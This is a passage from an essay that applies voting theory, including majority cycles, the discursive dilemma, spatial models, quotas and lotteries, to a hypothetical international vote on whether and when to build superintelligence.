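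The model fits better if Dean Ball is right that researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe. It also fits the gradual introduction of weaker AI, which governments can still restrict but which may leave a majority better off and unwilling to give it up. If safety research can make good progress during a halt, Messner and Polborn's model fits better.

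### Losers who can hope to win later

Repeated votes may also make a majority cycle less worrying. Pluralist political theorists think democracy is more stable when people belong to many overlapping groups, so that opponents on one question can be allies on the next. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that the preference patterns pluralists consider stabilising are essentially the ones social choice theorists consider unstable. If every majority can be replaced by another, today's losers have a reason to accept defeat and keep taking part.

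*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) gives a short proof of part of this. If a voter loses every pairwise vote, the majority's preferences must be that voter's ranking reversed. The voter's ranking isn't circular, so the majority's preferences aren't either. When there is a majority cycle, then, no voter loses every pairwise vote. In the three-bloc example, the never bloc is on the winning side in five of the six votes, and the other two blocs are in four each.

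When preferences are single-peaked, some voters can lose every time. If more than half of voters ranked the options never, conditional, delay, build, anyone with the opposite ranking would lose all six pairwise votes. A cycle prevents this, but with four or more options there can also be a Condorcet winner and still nobody who always loses. Miller also came to doubt that winning every comparison matters much politically, since a voter can lose a few minor ones and still get their favourite option. By the same reasoning, winning several comparisons does little for a bloc whose worst option is adopted.

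The argument depends on there being another vote. Supporters of building can try again after a ban or a delay, but once superintelligence exists, supporters of a ban may have nothing left to vote on. Majorities might cycle among the options, but the cycle would end only when build won. Suppose build, conditional and never each had a one-in-three chance of winning any given vote, and voting stopped once build won. The chance of building within ten votes would be 98%, even without counting cases where conditional permission led to it.

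The never bloc would therefore have little reason to accept a vote for building in the hope of doing better next time. Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish accepting the rules of a political system from accepting a particular result. Miller's argument is about accepting the rules, but a decision to build would also need people who expected no other chance to accept the result. The argument works better for choices among the other three options, as long as the losers live to see the next vote, which an 85-year-old who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may not.

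### When would different people want it?

Age and health could affect how long a delay people want. Bostrom derives the delay that maximises a person's expected remaining years of life. Let p₀ be the probability that building now kills everyone, m₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it succeeds, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best delay is

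t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies this to people with different life expectancies. As in the earlier comparison of building now with building after ten years, the risk falls by a tenth each year and success raises life expectancy to 1,400 years.

| Years of life expected without superintelligence | Best delay if the risk now is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
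|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |
| 40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20 | None | 4.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 | None | 0.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | None | None | 1.9 years |

People who are old or ill should prefer earlier dates because they are less likely to survive a long wait. Bostrom expects the same of people whose lives are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

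This reverses the more familiar pattern in *Voting on Majority Rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2004), which models older voters as more opposed to reform, partly because they have less time to enjoy the benefits. Superintelligence might give them more time, but that is a reason for them to support it only if they expect it to produce effective treatments before they die.

The formula describes only one kind of self-interest, as Bostrom acknowledges. An old person may want a longer delay for the sake of a grandchild, and people of the same age can disagree about the risk. In a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives his age as 58, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65 (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). So age alone is unlikely to predict how people would vote.

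A vote on dates alone could still have a stable result. In Bostrom's basic model, each extra year of waiting adds less safety than the one before, because there is less risk left to remove, while the yearly death rate stays the same. Each voter therefore has one best date, and preferences are single-peaked even if voters disagree about the risk.

By the median voter theorem, the median of their best dates then beats every other date in a majority vote. If the table's five groups were equal in size and agreed that the risk was 50%, a delay of 4.3 years would win. If death rates and beliefs stayed the same, a second vote two years later would choose the same date, because the median voter would want to wait another 2.3 years. But people's death rates rise as they age, new voters join, and evidence about the risk changes, so a later vote could choose a different date.

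Preferences can stop being single-peaked if voters expect waiting to become less dangerous. Suppose someone has ten years left on average and puts the current risk at 50%, and that in five years a treatment developed without superintelligence will cut their death rate by 90%. On Bostrom's other assumptions, building now gives them 700 expected years, building in five years gives 602, and building in 17 years gives 701. They would prefer building now or in 17 years to building in five, because waiting five years exposes them to the higher death rate before the treatment arrives and leaves little time to benefit from it. If enough voters had preferences like this, even a vote on dates could produce a majority cycle.

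A single date may also leave out part of the choice. Bostrom's fuller model separates the time spent developing a system from the pause between developing it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he tends to favour rapid development followed by a short pause. Two plans with the same launch date could carry very different risks, depending on how they divided the time. Voters would then be choosing both the development time and the length of the pause, and there might be no median plan that beats all the others.

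## Can the conditions for building be settled by vote?

Conditional permission also combines several choices. A treaty would have to specify which conditions must hold, how strict each one is and who decides whether it holds, and every combination of answers is a different policy. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence seem to have different policies in mind. In the press release by Hardin, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a stricter test than the adequate safety measures Russell asked for. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond our control, so on his view the safety condition can never hold.

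Even people who agree on the wording can disagree about whether the conditions hold. Suppose a treaty adopts the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and voters later have to decide whether to lift the prohibition. They form three equal groups:

| Group | Is there a consensus on safety? | Is public support strong? | Do both conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
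| Satisfied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubts public support | Yes | No | No |
| Doubts safety | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If voters decide on each condition separately, both pass and the prohibition ends. If they vote once, on whether both conditions hold, the prohibition stays. Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because a majority accepts each condition separately and a majority also denies that both hold.

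According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who called it the discursive dilemma, later showed that it can affect any group that judges connected questions. With three conditions, separate votes can support a conclusion that every voter rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work and two think they can afford it, but all three oppose buying it because each rejects a different claim. Similarly, if a treaty set three conditions for ending a prohibition on superintelligence, and each third of the voters thought a different condition had not been met, separate votes on the conditions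 would end the prohibition even though every voter thought it should continue.

Separate votes on each condition can lift the prohibition when a single vote on all of them would keep it, but the reverse can't happen. Anyone who thinks that all the conditions hold also thinks that each one does, so if a majority would lift the prohibition in a single vote, separate votes would lift it too. The single vote is therefore the more cautious procedure.

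### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent claims, P and Q, as well as the claim "P and Q" and its denial. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept either a claim or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the claims they accept). No rule can always produce collective judgments with these properties and also meet three conditions:

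- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The table above contains the main step of the proof. Two thirds of voters accept that there is a consensus on safety, two thirds accept that public support is strong, and two thirds accept that the conditions don't both hold. A rule that treats voters alike and claims alike must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. It can't consistently accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold, which implies the first two claims. This reasoning doesn't depend on majority rule, so it applies to any quota.

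Systematicity is similar to Arrow's independence condition but stronger. If we treat a ranking as a set of judgments such as "never is better than conditional", Condorcet's circular pattern is another case of inconsistent majority judgments.

### Ways to decide, and their costs

A premise-based procedure holds a separate vote on each condition and lifts the prohibition if they all pass. The results show which conditions the voters collectively think hold. But the procedure can lift the prohibition even when most voters think it should stay, and it rewards strategic voting. In the example, the group that doubts public support wants the prohibition to stay. If its members also vote no on safety, against their own judgment, that condition fails and the prohibition stays.

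A conclusion-based procedure holds only the vote on the decision itself. It follows the majority but doesn't explain the result. Laboratories would learn that the prohibition was staying, but not whether they needed better safety research or more public support, since most voters are satisfied on each point taken separately.

Mixing the two procedures gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. Suppose the voters first decide that there is a consensus on safety, and then that the conditions don't both hold. It follows that public support is too weak. If they instead start by deciding that public support is strong enough, and then that the conditions don't both hold, it follows that there is no consensus on safety. The prohibition stays in both cases, but the order determines the official reason for it.

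The Statement's wording suggests leaving the safety condition to scientists. This violates anonymity, because the scientists' judgments then count for more than other people's. In the example, it also lets them determine the whole decision, since the public support condition passes anyway.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports such a panel. If each of 11 experts independently has a 60% chance of judging safety correctly, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 experts, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the larger panel is right about 2% of the time. Nobody has a record of judging superintelligences, so it would be hard to know which case applied. The experts' errors probably wouldn't be independent either, because they would rely on many of the same tests. A panel that had to judge several connected questions could itself run into the discursive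 dilemma.

A high quota can prevent contradictions, for the same reason that it prevents majority cycles. The quota must be more than two thirds of the votes with two conditions, and more than three quarters with three. In the example, nothing gets more than two thirds, so the group would reach no judgment. Even when both conditions pass, only a minority may think that both hold. If 70% accept each condition, the share who accept both could be as low as 40%.

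The dilemma would also disappear if, for example, everyone who thought public support was strong also thought there was a consensus on safety. Majority judgments would then be consistent. Discussion might produce this kind of agreement, but a treaty can't guarantee it.

### Terms that are matters of degree

A condition such as "safe enough" also needs a number, or at least a standard. Voters would have to choose how much risk to accept, who certifies a system as safe and how countries share the gains. If they disagreed only about the acceptable risk, their preferences would probably be single-peaked, and the median voter's favourite would beat every alternative in a majority vote. When voters must settle two or more terms at once, there is usually no option that beats all the others.

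Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes the standard way to study such choices. Each possible policy is a point on a plane, each voter has a favourite point, and in the simplest version voters prefer whichever proposal is closer to it. Suppose the governments of three regions have these favourites, on scales from 0 to 10:

| Government | Strictness of the safety test | International control of certification |
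|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 5 |

The three governments' favourite proposals form a triangle. If a proposal isn't on the line through two of them, moving it a little way straight towards that line brings it closer to both, so those two governments outvote the third. No proposal is on all three such lines, so every proposal loses to some other proposal.

If the three favourites lay on one straight line, the middle one would be unbeatable. Charles Plott found the general condition in 1967. With an odd number of voters, all with different favourites, an unbeaten policy must be one voter's favourite, and the other favourites must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, express this with median lines, which have no more than half the favourites on either side. A policy is unbeaten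 only if every median line passes through it.

Suppose five governments each prefer policies closer to their own favourite. On a map of the possible policies, one favourite is in the middle and the other four are at equal distances to its north, south, east and west. No other policy can beat the middle one, because at most one government from each opposite pair would prefer it. But if the northern government's favourite shifts slightly east, the middle policy can lose 3–2 to one that is a very small step east and an even smaller step south, which is closer to the northern, southern and eastern governments' favourites.

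Even in a very large electorate, voting has a stable outcome only if opinions balance in this way. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) proved in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* that as many voters must want to move from that outcome in any range of directions as in the opposite range. Real opinions about risk and certification are unlikely to balance so exactly.

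### How far a series of votes can go

If every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a series of proposals, each beating the one before it, can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey (1976) proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* for voters who prefer policies closer to their own ideal.

A proposal loses to any point between itself and its mirror image in a median line, because a majority of voters have their favourite points on the line or beyond it. If the median lines don't all meet at one point, at least one of them has the proposal and the centre of opinion on the same side. The proposal's mirror image in that line is further from the centre than the proposal is, so a majority will accept a move outwards. An agenda setter can then repeat the step.

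McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two voters have exactly the same preferences anywhere in the space. To use the result, though, an agenda setter has to know how everyone will vote and be free to make as many proposals as necessary. Voters also have to vote sincerely and notice even tiny differences between proposals.

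Sharing the gains from superintelligence gives a simpler example. Suppose regions A, B and C vote on how to divide the gains, and each cares only about its own share:

| Proposal | A | B | C | Regions that prefer it to the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | |
| Exclude C | 50% | 50% | 0% | A and B |
| Exclude B | 70% | 0% | 30% | A and C |
| Equal thirds again | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | B and C |

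No other division would be safe, because at least one region must receive something, and the other two can always propose taking it and dividing it between themselves. Iversen and Goplerud (2018), in *Redistribution Without a Median Voter*, use the same kind of example to argue that nearly all economic policies have more than one dimension, even if everyone only wants more money.

McKelvey also found that an agenda can end at a policy that is worse for everyone than another available policy. Starting from equal thirds, A and B vote for 50–50–0. A and C then vote for 90–5–5. B and C then vote for a treaty that gives each region 20% and wastes the other 40%. Every region ends up worse off than at the start, although a majority voted for each change.

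### Settling one issue at a time

Legislatures don't usually move from policy to policy like this. Iversen and Goplerud summarise an explanation that the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle proposed in 1979, based on the US House of Representatives. The House divides its agenda among specialised committees, each of which can propose bills only on its own subject, and it restricts amendments by other members. These rules keep many proposals that could beat a policy from coming to a vote.

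The three governments could similarly vote on the safety test and international control of certification separately. The median favourite is 5 on each scale, so the result is (5, 5). A and B would vote against changing only the safety test, to 7, and A and C would vote against changing only international control, to 3. But B and C would both vote for a package of the two changes, because (7, 3) is closer to their favourites than (5, 5). The result is stable only while the rules forbid packages, and B and C have a reason to vote for changing those rules.

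Separate votes work even less well for dividing the gains. If the regions voted on each share separately, two of the three would always want the third's share to be zero, so nobody would get anything. They could instead agree on a formula, such as each region paying the same percentage of its AI profits into a fund that pays everyone in the world an equal amount. They would then only have to decide the percentage.

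Iversen and Goplerud describe an influential model of taxation that becomes one-dimensional in this way. If higher rates also reduce total income, people with below-average incomes want some redistribution but not a 100% tax, and the median voter decides the rate. But the regions must first agree on the formula. A region with high profits and few people would prefer one based on contributions, so the original dispute could become a dispute over formulas.

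Voting on one issue at a time also doesn't remove the discursive dilemma, because the dilemma arises when people vote separately on connected conditions. A procedure that keeps the terms from changing endlessly could still lift a prohibition that most voters want to keep.

### Results near the centre

A different reply to McKelvey is that votes can lead almost anywhere but usually end within a narrower range of options. *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues) describes research suggesting that most reasonable agendas end in the uncovered set, the set of options that can beat every other option either directly or in two steps. In the three-bloc example, this set contains every option except delay, which can't beat conditional permission even in two steps.

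When voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal, the uncovered set lies in a central region. Feld, Grofman and Miller use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how tightly voters' opinions limit the agenda setter. If voters know the full agenda and look ahead, the result can be further from the yolk's centre than the existing policy is, but by no more than four times the yolk's radius. In the example with three governments, the radius is about 2, so the limit is about 8, which barely matters on scales from 0 to 10. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be smaller relative to the spread of opinion when there are more voters. A vote among 190 governments would therefore probably limit the agenda setter more tightly than a vote in a council of three.

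Experiments give this reply some support. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) had groups of five and of 35 people decide by majority rule. The results fell overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when preferences changed. But Bianco and colleagues also note that results inside the set weren't necessarily stable.

The uncovered set helps much less with sharing the gains. It excludes the wasteful treaty, which equal thirds would beat unanimously, but it includes very unequal divisions. For example, 80–10–10 loses to equal thirds, but it beats 60–40–0, which beats equal thirds. The uncovered set contains every division of the full gains that gives each region something.

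Fairness might explain better than voting theory why an equal division stays in place. *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, a researcher's account of a later experiment, published on the American Political Science Association's site, notes that the uncovered set usually contains policies with fairly equal payoffs. People in the earlier experiments may have chosen those policies because they were fair. If so, the results are a weaker guide to how governments would behave, since governments may care less about treating one another equally than participants in an experiment do.

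### Who supports the finished terms

In the three-bloc example, 70% prefer conditional permission to building now, but this majority depends on both the never bloc (34%) and the conditional bloc (36%). The never bloc wants strict terms, while the conditional bloc wants terms that laboratories can eventually meet. Even if nobody deliberately drafts impossible conditions, the final terms could lose one bloc's support.

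Suppose we rate a treaty's terms from 0 to 10 for overall strictness. The never bloc rejects anything below 3, because it thinks a weak safety certificate would only make building look respectable. The conditional bloc rejects anything above 7, because it expects such terms to block superintelligence forever. Terms between 3 and 7 still beat building 70–30. But if each bloc votes for building when it rejects the terms, a treaty rated 2 loses 64–36 and one rated 8 loses 66–34.

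Listing several versions of conditional permission on the first ballot could split the vote of those who support it. If voters instead chose conditional permission first and voted on its terms later, the resulting treaty could fall outside the acceptable range, especially if they voted on risk, certification and sharing separately. A final vote on the whole text would let the majority reject such a treaty, but building would then continue unless a ban was already in force.

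## Does any voting rule give a stable answer?

The answer depends on what "stable" means, and people use the word for at least four different things:

- The rule always names exactly one winner.
- No majority would rather have another option than the winner.
- The winner stays the same when organisers add, remove or split options.
- No voter or bloc can gain by voting strategically.

Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, describes the worry that if every outcome has a majority against it, a society might keep replacing one outcome with another forever.

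The table applies these standards to seven rules, three of which need explaining. Two-round voting holds a runoff between the two options with the most first choices. Minimax picks the option whose worst one-against-one defeat is the smallest. The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is its smallest majority. Conditional beats build with 70% and build beats never with 66%, so the chain from conditional to never has strength 66. The strongest chain from never to conditional has strength 64, so conditional ranks above never.

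| Rule | Winner in the three-bloc example | Elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one | Same result if an option splits into near-identical versions | Winner survives removing any one loser in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Conditional | No | No | No |
| Two-round voting | Never | No | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | Never | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Conditional | No | No | Yes |
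| Minimax | Conditional | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Conditional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Conditional | Yes | Yes | No |

Splitting an option does the most damage under two-round voting. If supporters of conditional permission divide evenly between two versions, "never" and "build" reach the runoff, and "build" wins 66–34.

All seven rules produce a single winner unless votes tie exactly, but some reasonable rules tie more often. One is the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) reports that the Swiss cantons of Bern and Nidwalden use it when three or more proposals qualify in a referendum. If the invented electorate used it to choose among all four options, "never" and "conditional" would tie at two wins each.

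Each of the four options loses to some other option in a one-against-one majority vote, so no rule can choose an option that every majority accepts. All seven rules follow the majority when only two options are left, so any rule's winner changes if the ballot is cut to that winner and an option that beats it. Under instant runoff, "never" still wins if any single losing option is removed, but it loses to "build" once "conditional" and "delay" are both gone.

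Voters might still leave a winner in place if they think one step ahead. The build and never blocs could replace conditional with never, but build could then replace never. The never bloc likes build less than conditional, so it has a reason not to make the first change. Voters have similar reasons not to replace never or build. Delay is less secure because the build and never blocs can replace it with conditional, and the only option that beats conditional is never, which both blocs prefer to delay. Three of the four options could therefore last if voters were cautious enough, but this kind of stability doesn't help anyone choose among them.

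The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that all seven rules sometimes reward strategic voting. But Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, show that if voters' rankings are sure to produce a Condorcet winner, majority rule is the only non-dictatorial rule that resists strategic voting. A voter who prefers another option to the Condorcet winner already ranks it higher, so a false ballot can't help it beat the winner head-to-head. A false ballot might still create a cycle, as strategic voters may have done in Bern, and then the result depends on how the rule breaks cycles.

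### Dropping the weakest majority

Ranked pairs breaks the circle in the three-bloc example by dropping its weakest majority, the 64% who prefer never to conditional. The usual argument for this is that the weakest majority is the easiest to overturn. More than 14% of the electorate would have to switch sides to reverse it, compared with 16% for build over never and 20% for conditional over build.

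Split Cycle, a newer rule, applies the same idea to every circle at once. It stops counting the smallest majority in each circle as a defeat, as *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) explains. In the invented electorate, this removes never's two 64% majorities and leaves conditional as the only undefeated option. *Split Cycle* (2020) argues that a circle should raise the threshold for one option to defeat another, "but not infinitely". Some other rules treat any three options in a circle as tied, however large the majorities are.

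This seems a sensible way to break a circle if somebody has to, but the majorities can be very close in size. If slightly more than 1% of the electorate moved from the conditional bloc to the never bloc, the majority preferring build to never would become the weakest, and ranked pairs would choose a permanent ban.

Combining two electorates can also give a surprising result. Suppose the three-bloc electorate votes in one half of the world, and the other half, with equally many voters, has these rankings:

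- 55%: conditional, never, delay, build
- 45%: never, conditional, delay, build

Under ranked pairs, each half of the electorate, which could be a separate region, chooses conditional permission. If the halves vote together, they choose a permanent ban. The ban is the Condorcet winner because it beats conditional permission with 54.5% of the vote, building with 67% and delay with 82%.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that ranked pairs and every other rule that doesn't use chance and always elects Condorcet winners can give such results, even with three options and no more than nine voters. It also proves that, given a few basic requirements, no rule without chance can both keep a shared choice when two electorates are combined and remain unaffected when an option is split. The Borda count would keep conditional here, but drafters could change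 its result by splitting an option.

### Approval and scores

Approval voting asks each voter which options are acceptable and elects the one with the most approvals. The result depends on where each bloc draws its line:

| Options approved | Build | Never | Conditional | Delay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bloc approves only its favourite | 30 | 34 | 36 | 0 | Conditional |
| Build bloc approves its top two, the others one | 30 | 64 | 36 | 0 | Never |
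| Conditional bloc approves its top three, the others one | 66 | 34 | 36 | 36 | Build |
| Build bloc approves one, never bloc three, conditional bloc two | 30 | 34 | 70 | 70 | Conditional and delay tie |

Each bloc can approve one, two or three options without contradicting its ranking, which makes 27 combinations. Conditional wins outright in 17, and never and build each win outright in two. The other six are ties between conditional and either delay or build. Delay can't win alone, because every bloc that approves it also approves conditional.

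Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) proved in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* that the same sincere voters can produce every possible election result under approval voting. Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that this is a virtue, because where voters draw the line between approval and disapproval can reflect how strongly they feel, which a ranking leaves out. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) responded in *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* that small changes in voters' decisions can swing the outcome and that small groups can manipulate it.

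Under approval voting, a build supporter who could live with a ban but would hate to see a halt run by a rival government has good reason to approve both build and ban. A supporter who felt the same way but expected build to win would approve only build. Someone reading the two ballots couldn't tell whether the voters felt differently about the options or expected different results.

Score voting lets voters show more. Suppose voters give each option 0 to 10 points, and the highest total wins. These scores match the blocs' rankings:

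| | Build bloc | Never bloc | Conditional bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Never | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Delay | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Conditional wins easily if everyone is honest. But the never bloc can lower conditional from 7 to 2 and delay from 3 to 1. The conditional bloc can respond by raising build from 5 to 8 and delay from 8 to 9. The totals per 100 voters are then:

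| Option | Honest scores | Never bloc exaggerates | Conditional bloc responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 688 | 518 | 518 |
| Never | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Build | 480 | 480 | 588 |
| Delay | 390 | 322 | 358 |

The winner changes from conditional to never and then to build, although no voter has scored a less preferred option above a more preferred one. If voters exaggerate until they give only 0s and 10s, score voting becomes approval voting.

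They might even give points only to their favourite, as Sightline Institute (2017) warns, since any points for a second choice could help it beat the first. Score voting then gives the same result as plurality. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) adds that voters who understand the tactics gain an advantage over those who don't. FairVote campaigns for instant runoff, so it has a stake in the argument, but tactical voters do gain an advantage in the example.

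Scoring has one clear advantage when organisers change the ballot. If voters keep their scores, removing a losing option doesn't change the other totals. But voters may change their scores. With only "never" and "build" left, "never" wins by 580 to 480 on the honest scores, but "build" would win by 660 to 340 if everyone then used the full scale.

Score voting can also elect an option that most voters like less than another. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 60 give "never" 10 points and "conditional" 9, while 40 give "never" 0 and "conditional" 10. "Conditional" wins by 940 to 600, though 60 voters prefer "never". That looks fair if the scores are honest and a point means the same to everyone, but a treaty conference would have no way to check either condition.

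### Quotas and vetoes

A quota can prevent circles instead of breaking them. With four options, a quota above three quarters is enough, because a circle would then require at least one voter to agree with every step, which is impossible for someone who ranks the options consistently. For k options, the same argument gives a quota above 1 − 1/k.

Exactly three quarters isn't enough. Suppose four equal groups have these rankings:

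- Build, delay, conditional, never
- Delay, conditional, never, build
- Conditional, never, build, delay
- Never, build, delay, conditional

Building beats delay, delay beats conditional permission, conditional permission beats a ban, and a ban beats building, each with 75% of the vote. The same pattern works for any number of options, and the majorities grow as options are added, so no quota short of unanimity prevents cycles in general, as the blogger MacIver (2017) points out. If negotiators listed ten versions of conditional permission, they would need a quota above 90% to rule out a cycle.

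In the three-bloc example, a quota above three quarters prevents cycles, but the only change that can pass is from delay to conditional permission. The result therefore depends on the default. If building is the default, it continues, and if a permanent ban is in force, it stays. If the default is delay, conditional permission replaces it.

Under quotas of this kind, a tied option can also gain votes and still not win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule requiring a supermajority for either of two options therefore violates the last of May's requirements.

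A lower quota is enough if opinions have the right shape. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a 64% quota can prevent cycles and guarantee an unbeaten option. Each policy in their model is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the quota they need is

1 − (d/(d + 1))<sup>d</sup>.

The required share of the vote is 50% with one dimension, about 56% with two and 58% with three. It keeps rising as dimensions are added, but never passes 63.2%. The average of the voters' favourite policies then cannot be defeated, since no rival can win more than the required share against it.

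The result depends on two main assumptions: that voters judge policies in a fairly regular way, for example by their distance from a favourite, and that these favourites are concentrated in one central region and thin out around it. Opinion on tax rates may fit the second assumption. The three-bloc example violates it, and opinion on superintelligence may too, because people who want to build now and people who want a permanent ban could form large groups with few voters between them.

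A 64% quota happens to work in the invented electorate anyway. If a defeat requires more than 64% of voters, both majorities for "never" fall just short, and "conditional" is the only undefeated option. This result depends on the particular numbers, and with a quota above 66%, "never" is also undefeated.

Caplin and Nalebuff's formula has a possible precedent in medieval Venice. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, show that the procedure used from 1268 to elect the doge, the city's ruler, required a supermajority in line with the formula. In the last stage, a candidate needed votes from 25 of the 41 electors, or 61%.

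Drafters can also combine a ranked rule with a quota that protects only the status quo. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) sets one sensible condition for doing so: if the status quo would win without the quota, it must also win with it. Suppose building is the status quo, 70% of voters prefer conditional permission to building, 70% prefer delay to building, and everyone prefers conditional permission to delay. Conditional permission wins if replacing the status quo takes two thirds of the vote, but building wins if it takes three quarters.

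Vetoes prevent cycles however many options there are. This follows from a theorem by Kenjiro Nakamura, restated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011). A group is winning if it can impose its preference between two options. The theorem concerns the smallest collection of winning groups such that no voter belongs to all of them. Cycles are impossible if and only if there are fewer options than groups in that collection. Under majority rule, no bloc in the example belongs to all three pairs, so cycles are possible with three options. But a voter with a veto belongs to every winning group, so no such collection exists to limit the number of options.

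Giving one bloc a veto can let it decide the group's whole ranking. If a majority counts only when it includes the never bloc, build's 66% victory over never no longer counts. The remaining majorities rank the options never, conditional, delay, build, which is that bloc's own ranking. Giving the veto to either of the other blocs instead would produce that bloc's ranking. If all three have vetoes, the group can agree only that conditional is better than delay.

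A group that can't reach its quota may have to keep voting until somebody gives in. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that votes repeatedly on two options until one gets the required supermajority, while delay hurts every member. The supermajority requirement shifts power from the median voter to more extreme voters. Kwiek doesn't conclude that simple majority is best, because simple majority ignores how strongly people feel. But a high quota meant to force governments to compromise could reward those most willing to hold out.

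### Letting chance decide

Some rules avoid the impossibility theorems by using a lottery. The simplest is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that person's favourite. In the invented electorate, "build" has a 30% chance, "never" 34% and "conditional" 36%. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and an honest ballot then gets that voter their favourite.

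According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), Gibbard's 1977 work on such rules implies that random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof ones that never choose an option when everyone prefers another. The drawback is that a small minority always has a chance of deciding for everyone. If 1% of voters want to build immediately and the other 99% rank that option last, it still has a 1% chance of being chosen.

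A maximal lottery uses the one-against-one votes instead. The American mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed it in 1984, and others found versions of it independently. It is a set of probabilities such that the policy drawn would, on average, do at least as well as any rival in a majority vote. Formally, if M is the table of majority margins and p the list of probabilities, then

p<sup>T</sup>M ≥ 0.

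Delay gets no chance in the invented electorate. Let b, n and c be the probabilities of build, never and conditional. The average margin against each of these three options must be zero:

- Against build, conditional wins by 40 points and never loses by 32, so 40c = 32n.
- Against never, build wins by 32 points and conditional loses by 28, so 32b = 28c.
- Against conditional, never wins by 28 points and build loses by 40, so 28n = 40b.

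The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the lottery gives build a 28% chance, ban a 40% chance and conditional permission a 32% chance. The lottery beats delay by 32 points on average.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. If two electorates choose the same lottery, their union chooses it too. Splitting the conditional option into several versions leaves their combined chance at 32%. Brandl and Brandt proved that no rule can combine this consistency across electorates with this resistance to splitting unless it uses chance. Given some basic requirements, the maximal lottery is the only rule with the first of these two properties and a slightly stronger form of the second.

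*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that using chance avoids some kinds of strategic voting, but not all. If the build bloc ranked a ban first, the ban would become a Condorcet winner and win for certain. On a scale where the bloc values conditional permission at 0 and building at 100, it would gain from this if it valued a ban at more than about 47.

The lottery can also change suddenly. Suppose members of the build bloc gradually come to prefer conditional to never. When just under 14% of the electorate have switched, the lottery gives never about a 55% chance and conditional 44%, but slightly above 14%, conditional wins for certain. Ranked pairs chooses conditional both before and after.

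Lotteries have a long history in politics, and ancient Athens used them to select officials. Brandl and colleagues think people would be more likely to accept them for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, because luck evens out over time. For a US presidential election, they expect many people to see a lottery as a failure of democracy. They also note that their probabilities can stand for shares of a budget or of time, which involves no luck. This wouldn't work for the decision to build superintelligence, because the world can't build a fraction of one.

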